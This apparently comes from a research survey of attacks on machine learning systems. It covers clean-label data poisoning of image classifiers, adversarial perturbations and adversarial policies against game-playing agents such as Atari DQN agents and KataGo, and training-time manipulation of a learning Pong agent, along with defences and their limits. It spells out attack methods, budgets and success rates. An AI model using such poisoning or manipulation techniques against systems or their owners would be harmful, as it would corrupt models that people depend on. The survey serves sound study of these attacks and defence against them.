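$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p(\Delta)}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p(\Delta)\rVert}$$

This is zero when the two gradients point the same way. The formula ignores their lengths, which vary greatly over the course of training.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the ordinary training loss and $g_t$ the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is the loss on the target with its wrong label. A training step of size $\alpha$ changes the attacker's loss by approximately $-\alpha\, g_t \cdot g$. If the dot product is positive, a step that fits the training data better also makes the wrong label more likely. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the two gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, ordinary training also drives the attacker's loss down to a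 point where its gradient vanishes.

Constant alignment is a strong assumption, because the attacker computes the poison at a single setting of the weights, taken from a network already trained on clean data, while the victim's network passes through many other settings. Geiping and colleagues measured the average alignment and found that it stayed positive throughout training in their poisoned run but became negative after the first phase in a clean run.

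The search takes 250 steps. After each step, the attacker trims the changes so that no pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, moves by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. The attacker runs the search from eight random starting points and keeps the best result. During the search, they also shift, crop and flip the poisoned images at random, because victims commonly do this to their training images. This raised the success rate against such a victim from 33% to 91%.

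The main experiments used a grey-box attack, in which the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting weights or the order of its training images. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and $\varepsilon = 16$, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs against ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, compared with 42.5% for *MetaPoison* and 1.25% for feature collision, which Geiping and colleagues ran within their own procedure.

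Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and $\varepsilon = 8$, it succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues tried ten targets and trained one network for each. Making the poison took under four hours on one graphics processor, whereas *MetaPoison* would have needed over 500 days.

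This attack is harder than its poison rate suggests. All the poisoned images come from one class, and an average ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the data, so the attacker has altered about half of that class. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, searched Google Images for the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. No single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results for any class. An attacker who controls one website would therefore struggle to poison half of a class.

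Geiping and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's images without disclosing its design. They designed the poison on a ResNet-18 surrogate, altered 0.1% of the images with the larger limit $\varepsilon = 32$, and had the service train on the result five times. They wanted the model to label a single image of an otter as a Labrador retriever. That label was among the model's top five answers in all five runs, but it was the first answer in only one, the only run that would count as a success by the standard used elsewhere in the paper.

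### The attacks under a common test

Schwarzschild and colleagues suspected that published success rates depended on how each group had set up its experiments. They rebuilt the feature-collision attack with 50 poisons on a small network, where it succeeded in 92% of 100 trials, and then changed one condition at a time. The success rate fell to:

- 51% when the network's original training used a more common optimisation method and randomly cropped and flipped images
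- 16% when the victim adapted a network that had learned from a different data set, as in genuine transfer learning
- 7% when no pixel value could change by more than 8
- 7% when the target image appeared as its mirror image
- 4% when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of the small network.

The mirror-image result matters for attacks on physical objects because a camera never takes exactly the same picture of a bag or a car twice.

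The poison rate alone was also a poor measure of the attacker's budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. The success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%, while that of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the convex polytope attack, which was designed to work on networks the attacker had never seen. The attacker surrounds the target's features with the poisons' features, rather than making each poison match the target, so that $f(t)$ is a weighted average of the poisons' features. Because the last layer is linear, the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. If the network classifies all the poisons as dogs, it also classifies the target as a dog. A later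 version, bullseye polytope, places the target's features near the centre of the poisons' features.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran these attacks under the same rules on CIFAR-10, with random targets and $\varepsilon = 8$. The attacker could poison 1% of the data, which meant 25 images for transfer learning and 500 for training from scratch. For transfer learning, the white-box attacker knew the victim's early layers, and the black-box attacker had to design the poison on a different network.

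| Attack | Transfer learning, white-box | Transfer learning, black-box | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The last column averages three victim architectures. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials when the victim was a ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker used to design the poison, but in only 8% when the victim was VGG11, an older architecture. The attacker can reduce this gap by designing the poison on several architectures at once. Geiping and colleagues used six networks, two of each architecture, and raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%.

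### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later measurements of gradient matching still disagree. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% over 100 tests on CIFAR-10. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, followed Schwarzschild and colleagues' protocol with 500 poisons and a ResNet-18, and got success rates of 75% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 95% at $\varepsilon = 16$. They ran only 20 trials per setting, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 75% and the earlier 45%.

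An attack's success depends partly on the choice of target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%. More than half of the 900 attacks worked in all eight training runs, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of runs.

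Xu and colleagues could predict much of this difference without running an attack. They trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image received its correct label during training. Among airplane images, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 that the networks classified most consistently, and 94% of the time on the 50 they classified least consistently. The second figure may overstate the attack's effect, because clean networks already give some of these images the label the attacker wants. For a small group of difficult images, raising the poison rate from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. The prediction method was unreliable on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and fewer images in each.

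An attacker who can choose among many targets will therefore do better than the average, but one who needs a particular image misclassified may do much worse.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) made it more practical to calculate how each poisoned image affects a network over the whole of a short training run. It used this calculation to raise the network's overall error. Corrupting 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training data cut accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack cut it by less than one percentage point. The attack alters labels as well as images, so it is not clean-label.

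*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how a small edit to a training example would change the trained weights. Editing 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data could work about as well as inserting explicit poison examples. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that the method changes behaviour reliably only in image models, and that its effects on language models fade with longer training.

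Han and colleagues also tested a defence that compares every training image with a few that the defender already knows to be clean or poisoned. With 20 known clean images and two known poisons, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and cut the success of gradient matching to 5% or less, while discarding no more than 2% of the training data. The difficulty is finding the first two poisons. In a study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators inspected poisoned data sets and missed over 86% of poisons of this kind.

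## Deceiving a trained game-playing agent

An attacker can also make an agent fail without interfering with its training or changing its policy. Some attackers alter what a trained agent observes, and others simply play against it.

### The fast gradient sign method

Many attacks on observations build on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived from a linear model. Such a model computes $g(x) = w \cdot x$ from $n$ input numbers. Suppose the attacker may change each number by at most $\varepsilon$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the output by

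$$w \cdot \eta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \eta_i$$

Each term is largest when $\eta_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$ and the maximum allowed size, $\varepsilon$. The perturbation $\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ therefore raises the output the most, by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the $n$ weights.

The limit applies to each number separately, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs. The Atari agents discussed below receive 28,224 numbers at each step. If every weight has size $m$, changing each number by 0.001 in the right direction raises the output by about $28m$. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the output typically moves by only about $0.17m$. A model can therefore tolerate random noise but fail under a deliberately chosen perturbation of the same size.

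A neural network is not linear, but the attacker can approximate its loss $J$ near the input $x$ by a linear function. The gradient then takes the place of the weights:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The method is fast because a single backward pass computes the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Logistic regression's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training the same kind of network on both clean and FGSM images, a defence known as adversarial training, reduced that error rate to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%.

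The researchers who introduced FGSM took its success as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this explanation. Many networks are made up of many linear pieces, and the straight path from an image to its FGSM version crossed many of them, usually more than a path in a random direction did. FGSM evidently finds harmful directions even where its linear approximation is poor.

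### Attacking Atari agents

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied FGSM to agents playing the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN and with TRPO and A3C, whose networks output a probability for each action. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best. Each policy received the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels.

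FGSM changes an input to raise the loss on its correct label, but a game frame has no label. Huang and colleagues instead used the action $a^*$ that the policy rated highest, assuming that a well-trained policy is usually right. The loss is then $-\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$, and raising it makes that action less likely.

DQN needed an extra step. A tiny change in the input almost never changes which action has the highest value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. To get a usable gradient, they converted the action values into probabilities:

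$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(x,b)}}$$

They used these probabilities only to compute the perturbation. During the game, the agent still chose the action with the highest value.

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of bounding the perturbation. With $d$ input numbers, these were:

- a limit of $\varepsilon$ on the change to any one number (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), for which the best perturbation is $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$
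- a limit of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ on the perturbation's ordinary length (the $\ell_2$ norm), for which it is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\;\nabla_x J / \lVert \nabla_x J\rVert_2$
- a limit of $\varepsilon d$ on the sum of all the changes (the $\ell_1$ norm), for which the attacker changes the numbers with the largest gradients as far as they will go.

At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the $\ell_1$ budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 pixel values from black to white. In one Pong frame, the attack used its budget to draw a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

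All the policies were vulnerable. In many cases, changing each pixel by no more than 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. DQN policies were more susceptible than the others, especially to these small changes to each pixel in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For a given $\varepsilon$, large changes to a few pixels did the most harm.

A perturbation of 0.001 is invisible but hard to deliver, because an ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 steps, each nearly four times that size, and rounding would erase the change. The attacker would have to add the perturbation inside the agent's software, after the program has converted the image to decimals.

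### How much a black-box attacker knows

Huang and colleagues then withheld information from the attacker in two stages. In the first, the attacker knew the victim's architecture, training algorithm and settings, but not its weights. It trained a surrogate policy in the same way and computed the perturbations on that. In the second, harder stage, the attacker did not know the algorithm or its settings either, so it used a surrogate trained with a different algorithm.

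The attacks did the most damage when the attacker had the agent's real weights, less when the attacker used a surrogate trained with the same algorithm, and the least when the surrogate was trained with a different algorithm. Even the attacks that used a different algorithm significantly reduced the agents' scores in most games. When they changed a few pixels by large amounts, they were nearly as effective as attacks using the real weights for most combinations of game and algorithm.

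These "black-box" attackers still knew a lot about their victims. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) points out that both needed access to the victim's environment to train a surrogate. Anyone can get an Atari game, but a company's robot-training simulator may be private. Huang and colleagues also used one network architecture for all three algorithms, so the surrogate shared the victim's architecture even in the harder setting.

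An attacker who can query the victim can train a surrogate without access to the environment. Xiao and colleagues describe an attacker who sends observations to the victim, records the action values it returns, and trains the surrogate to imitate them. The attacker can also estimate the gradient by moving each input number slightly up and then down. This takes two queries per number, or 56,448 for a single Atari observation, and Xiao and colleagues consider it too slow to use during a game.

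Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, used only queries and very small changes. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate perturbations, to search for pixels that would make another action more probable than the policy's preferred one. In the game Breakout, changing one pixel per frame markedly lowered the scores of policies trained with four different algorithms. Against the DQN policy, attacking about 1% of the frames was enough. The attacker needed to see the probability of every action, which a deployed system might not reveal.

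FGSM is designed to change the agent's next action, which may barely affect the agent's score. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network, AAT, on records of earlier attacks. It chooses each perturbation based on the preceding ones, to lower the score for the whole game. Their black-box attacker had no information about the victim but could train a substitute in the same environment. The table gives average scores in Breakout over ten runs. PPO is a later relative of TRPO.

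| Attack | DQN | A3C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 385 | 427 |
| FGSM, white-box | 34 | 35 | 41 |
| FGSM, black-box | 118 | 120 | 130 |
| AAT, white-box | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| AAT, black-box | 28 | 20 | 20 |

The attacks again did much more harm when the attacker had knowledge of the victim, though the better attack did more harm without it than FGSM did with it. DQN was no more vulnerable to FGSM here than the other algorithms, so Huang and colleagues' contrary finding may depend on the game or the size of the perturbation. He and colleagues also attacked policies that had undergone adversarial training. FGSM had little effect on these policies, but AAT still lowered their scores.

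### Opponents that win by playing badly

A pedestrian can choose where to walk but cannot add noise to a car's camera image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) therefore trained policies for an attacker who controls only another player in the trained agent's environment.

If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. Let $T$ be the rule that gives the next state from the current state and both players' actions. The adversary then faces a game for one player, with the rule

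$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

and can learn to win it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker has to play many games against the victim and observe its actions, but needs no access to its weights.

The victims were simulated robots that had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normally trained blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and stopped the runner in 86% of games.

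To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues replaced the adversary's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, ordinary one. The runner then won 99% of games, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games, which shows that the sight of a strange opponent was not enough to defeat the runner.

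The adversary trained for less than 3% as many time steps as its victim. Further training against this adversary protected the runner from it, but when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that beat the retrained runner, this time physically obstructing it.

### Beating KataGo

These robots played worse than people would, so a more capable agent might be harder to deceive. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses these estimates to search ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program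 examines before each move.

Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's access as grey-box. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or compute gradients through it. An ordinary opponent does not have this access, but anyone with a copy of the program does. The attacker also used older KataGo networks, which the developers publish. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the current version, so it played the older, weaker networks first.

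During training, the adversary learned only from its own moves, while KataGo's network stayed frozen. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that learns by self-play uses its own network for both sides.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules used for computer Go. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

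They repeated the attack against this protected version and produced a quite different adversary. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected program at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

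Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary is a weak Go player that loses to human amateurs.

The adversary transferred only weakly to programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it would not have won these games by ordinary play. It also still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so its search was often wrong.

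The attack transferred much better when people played it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server unconnected to the research team. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the strategy against several programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The players needed neither the program's weights nor its network's output, so a strategy found on a public program could also work against a private one.

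### Why retraining did not remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began playing 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, and it won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits. The adversary still captured rings, though in a slightly different way.

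In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences, training new adversaries against each defended program. The table lists their results alongside the two from Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate | KataGo-style victim's visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
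| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows come from different adversaries with different amounts of training, so they can't be used to rank the defences. More search helped the network. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

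Another adversary beat the December 2023 network without using rings. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Training it took 6% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. It won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against the adversary. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary but not the last one, whose rings differed mainly in their size and in the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who would defend the same way. KataGo had apparently learned to handle the examples in its training without learning the general rule. A separate adversary, which had never played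 any of the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

One suggested cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly, but an adversary trained against it still won by capturing rings. They consider self-play a likelier cause, though they did not test this, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its mistake.

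Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, obtained a better result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, not against an adversary trained to beat the new network. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy, so success on old games is weak evidence that the network would resist a new adversary.

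AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo itself now has transformer networks. They play more strongly, but none of these studies trained an adversary against them, and they should not be assumed safe, since the earlier transformer was defeated. Retraining has made KataGo harder to attack, but no defence that Tseng and colleagues tested withstood a newly trained adversary.

In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as retraining KataGo. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks to train on with less computation. They also suggest updating the program while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. Its policy would then no longer be fixed, and a hostile opponent could influence what it learns.

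## Manipulating the policy an agent learns while it plays Pong

If an agent is still learning, altering its screen can also change its policy, because the agent trains on what it sees. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) tried to use this for policy induction, their term for teaching an agent a policy that the attacker chooses. They attacked a DQN agent that was learning to play Pong, with the goal of making it lose.

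### How a deep Q-network updates its estimates

A DQN agent trains on random batches of records $(s_t, a_t, r_{t+1}, s_{t+1})$ from its replay memory, because training on the records in order would give the network long runs of nearly identical screens.

It also keeps a second network, $\hat Q$, which is a copy of the main network $Q$ from a little earlier. If the program calculated its targets with the main network, every change to the weights would move the targets too, and the estimates could swing back and forth. The copy's weights, $\theta^-$, stay fixed for a while, and the target is

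$$y = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s_{t+1}, a'; \theta^-)$$

Training moves $Q(s_t, a_t; \theta)$ towards this target, and every $c$ steps the program copies the main network's weights $\theta$ into $\theta^-$. This copy, called the target network, is a normal part of training and is unrelated to the attacker's target policy.

At first the agent acts at random to find out what its actions do. As training goes on, it acts at random less often and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The attack relies on this decline in random actions, because an agent that acts at random ignores what is on the screen.

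### The attack

Before the victim starts learning, the attacker trains a separate DQN on a reward of their own. This gives them the target policy, $\pi_{adv}$. They also set up a surrogate of the victim, with random weights and its own target network. Once the victim starts to play, the attacker repeats the following steps:

1. Record the victim's screen, action and reward, and intercept the next screen, $s_{t+1}$.
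2. Look up the action that the target policy would take there, $\pi_{adv}(s_{t+1})$.
3. Find a small perturbation $\delta$ for which the surrogate's target network gives that action the highest value on the screen $s_{t+1} + \delta$.
4. Train the surrogate on the altered record, and show the altered screen to the victim.

In the third step, the attacker searches for an adversarial example, using any method that can target a chosen output. In the full attack, Behzadan and Munir used the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which computes how strongly each pixel affects each output and changes the most influential pixels. The attacker has to finish before the victim sees the screen, either by predicting the next screen, working faster than the victim samples the game, or delaying the picture.

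### One update in numbers

Suppose the ball is approaching and the victim moves its paddle up. Nobody scores, so the reward is 0. The victim currently values "up" at 0.50 on this screen and "stand still" at 0.49. On the next screen, its target network gives "up" 0.60, "stand still" 0.20 and "down" −0.10. With a discount of 0.99, the target is $0.99 \times 0.60 = 0.594$. If one training step closes a tenth of the gap, the value of "up" on the first screen rises from 0.50 to about 0.509, and the victim will make the same move next time. (A real network's other estimates would shift a little as well.)

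The attacker wants the victim to move down next, so they alter the next screen to make the surrogate rate "down" highest. The perturbation transfers to the victim's target network, which now gives "up" 0.10, "stand still" 0.05 and "down" 0.30. The training target falls to $0.99 \times 0.30 = 0.297$, and the same training step lowers the value of the victim's first move to about 0.480. "Stand still" now has a higher value, 0.49, so the victim has learned to avoid a good move.

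Behzadan and Munir argue that such updates steer the victim towards the attacker's policy, but the formula for the target supports a weaker conclusion. The target includes the highest action value on the altered screen but not which action has it. If the perturbation had given "down" a value of 0.80, the target would have been 0.792 and the update would have strengthened the good move. The attacker chooses which action has the highest value but not how high that value is, so the effect on earlier moves is closer to disruption than to steering.

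The altered screen also makes the victim move down, miss the ball and receive a reward of −1, which the attacker cannot change. If the point ends there, the target for "down" on the altered screen is −1. One training step lowers the value of "down" from 0.30 to 0.17, and a second lowers it to about 0.05, below the 0.10 for "up". The perturbation then no longer works, and the attacker needs a new one, which is why the surrogate has to keep learning alongside the victim. Attacks that falsify the reward do not have this problem.

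### What happened in Pong

Behzadan and Munir first tested whether perturbations could control a DQN's choices. At intervals during training, they took 100 random records from the replay memory and used the network's weights to search for changes to the next screen that would make it choose a different, randomly picked action. JSMA always succeeded, while the success rate of FGSM fell by about one percentage point with every 100,000 further observations.

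To test transfer, Behzadan and Munir trained a second network on the same replay memory. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected this network. The test favoured transfer because the two networks had similar architectures and had learned from identical data. They also do not specify whether the second network chose the action the attacker wanted or only changed its action.

In the full attack, the attacker's reward was the negative of the game score. The attacked agent's score soon fell below that of an unattacked agent and stayed there for the rest of the experiment. Even the unattacked agent needed about 1.5 million steps, or 16 hours, to win just 51% of the time against a simple computer opponent.

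The result shows that the attack stopped the agent from learning to play well under attack. It is much weaker evidence that the agent learned the target policy, because almost any serious interference makes a Pong player lose. A better test would have counted how often the agent's action matched the target policy's, or used a target policy that an agent would not match simply by playing badly. Even so, Behzadan and Munir wrote in their 2018 survey that the attacker could manipulate the agent "towards an always-losing policy".

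They also compared the attacked agent only with an unattacked one, so random noise might have done as much damage. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) made that comparison with trained agents in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*. Their attacker watched an agent play and trained a network to predict its actions. Perturbations designed using that network changed the agent's next action more often than noise of the same size, but lowered its score barely more than the noise did. They argue that every study of this kind should use noise as its baseline.

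*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) raises the related objection that an attacker who can change any part of the observation can hide the ball, and then no agent could play well. Behzadan and Munir limited the size of the perturbations but let the attacker change pixels anywhere on the screen.

### How much the "black-box" attacker knew

Behzadan and Munir call their attack black-box because the attacker does not know the victim's architecture or weights. But the attacker sees every screen, action and reward, can alter every screen, and knows the reward function and roughly how often the victim updates its target network. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an attacker could infer an unknown reward function from the victim's behaviour, but they did not try this. The attacker also needs a copy of the game to train the target policy.

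Zhao and colleagues include the training algorithm and the environment in what this attacker can access, and call such set-ups grey-box. In their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir write that the attacker also knows the architecture, which contradicts their earlier description.

In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) share Xiao and colleagues' objection to assuming that an attacker has access to the victim's environment. They studied attackers who can alter the screens but otherwise only eavesdrop, in some cases without seeing the actions or the rewards. Such an attacker can train a network on a related task, like predicting the next screen, and use that network to design perturbations. These perturbations significantly lowered the scores of trained Atari agents. They attacked agents only after training, so their result does not show that an eavesdropper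 could also control what an agent learns.

### Attacking only some of the frames

An attacker in the real world would probably miss some observations. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) tested how many frames an attacker has to alter. They used FGSM to attack an agent that had learned Pong with the A3C algorithm, changing each pixel by no more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

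Altering only every tenth frame did little harm. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. The attacker can therefore skip most of the computation but still has to alter every frame.

In a third version, the attacker altered frames only when the agent's own estimate of its future reward was high, just before the agent was likely to score. Because of this timing, the attack did far more damage than altering every tenth frame, even though it altered slightly fewer frames per game (about 120, compared with 125).

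This was a white-box attack, since it used the agent's gradients and value estimates. FGSM was much more effective than random noise, in contrast to Zhao and colleagues' later result. The two findings are compatible, because their attacker had no access to the agent's weights and the attack lost part of its effect in the transfer.

Kos and Song finished training their agent before they attacked it, although later papers, including Behzadan and Munir's survey, describe their experiments as attacks during training. In a separate experiment, they let the agent resume learning on altered frames, and it became more resistant to FGSM, including to perturbations larger than those it had trained on.

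### Recovery from intermittent attacks

Behzadan and Munir's Pong experiment also left open whether the damage lasts, because they measured the agent's score while still altering its screen. The agent may have learned a losing policy, or the altered screens may have deceived it at each step, as they would deceive a trained agent. Distinguishing between these explanations requires stopping the attack and letting the agent keep playing.

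Later the same year, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, attacked DQN agents as they learned Breakout and Pong. The attack was white-box, so the attacker knew the network's weights at every step and needed no surrogate. It used FGSM to push the agent away from its best action towards any other, with no target policy. No pixel changed by more than 0.004, about one step of brightness in an ordinary image. The attack started when the agent had almost finished learning, and altered each observation with a fixed probability.

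| Share of observations altered | During the attack | Afterwards, on unaltered screens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or 40% | Score fell, then recovered | Almost as good as an unattacked agent |
| 80% or 100% | No recovery before the experiment ended | Severely worse |

The bottom row shows that the harm can outlast the attack, so the agent's policy had changed for the worse. But the attacker was not aiming for any particular policy, so the experiment does not show that a policy chosen by the attacker would persist. The threshold for recovery is between 40% and 80%, at least for these two games and this length of training.

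Behzadan and Munir attribute the recovery to the replay memory. The agent can adapt only when the memory holds enough altered screens for the random batches to represent them properly. This would account for the delay before the score starts to rise, but it does not explain why agents failed to recover at 80% and 100%, where altered screens fill the memory faster.

The agents trained under attack also did better than ordinary agents when every observation was altered at test time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, considered the gain small. They report that Behzadan and Munir's method raised the score in Pong under attack from −21, the worst possible, to −5; a perfect score is +21. They also found that putting altered screens into the replay memory often makes training unstable, and in other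 cases gives little protection against strong attacks.

They instead added a penalty to the training loss for any policy whose action probabilities change when the screen changes slightly. They proved that the most an attacker can take from the agent's expected return is

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $D$ is the largest change in the action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty makes $D$ smaller. As a guarantee, though, the formula is very loose. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800, while no two returns can differ by more than 200. The bound therefore says nothing unless $D$ is below about 1%. The penalty did make DQN and two other kinds of agent considerably more robust to white-box attacks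 in their experiments.

In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the agent practises against a simulated attacker. It chooses its actions from the altered observation, but the program calculates the learning target from the true one. In the example above, the target would stay at 0.594 even though the agent saw the altered screen. This prepares an agent for attacks after training, but it would not help the victim of a real attack during training, because the victim's program receives only the altered screens.

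### Noise in the weights

In their first paper, Behzadan and Munir had suggested a defence based on exploration, in which an agent acts at random more often when its performance drops. A year later they tested a different form of randomness. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, used NoisyNet, an existing method that adds random noise to a network's weights during training. Each noisy weight has the form

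$$\theta = \mu + \sigma\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number that the program keeps redrawing. The network learns both $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so it can adjust the amount of noise in each weight. The noise varies the agent's behaviour enough to replace random actions as a means of exploration. It might also make the victim harder to imitate, because a surrogate's random draws differ from the victim's.

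Behzadan and Munir ran the black-box training-time attack on agents learning three Atari games, starting once the agents' estimates had begun to settle. The ordinary DQN agents got steadily worse in all three games. The noisy agents' performance declined much less, and in Assault the attack hardly affected them. After training, the noisy agents also withstood white-box and black-box attacks better, most clearly black-box attacks. Behzadan and Munir conclude that the noise reduces transfer, though they call this a preliminary interpretation. They inferred it from the game scores, whereas in 2017 they had counted how many perturbations carried over from surrogate to victim.

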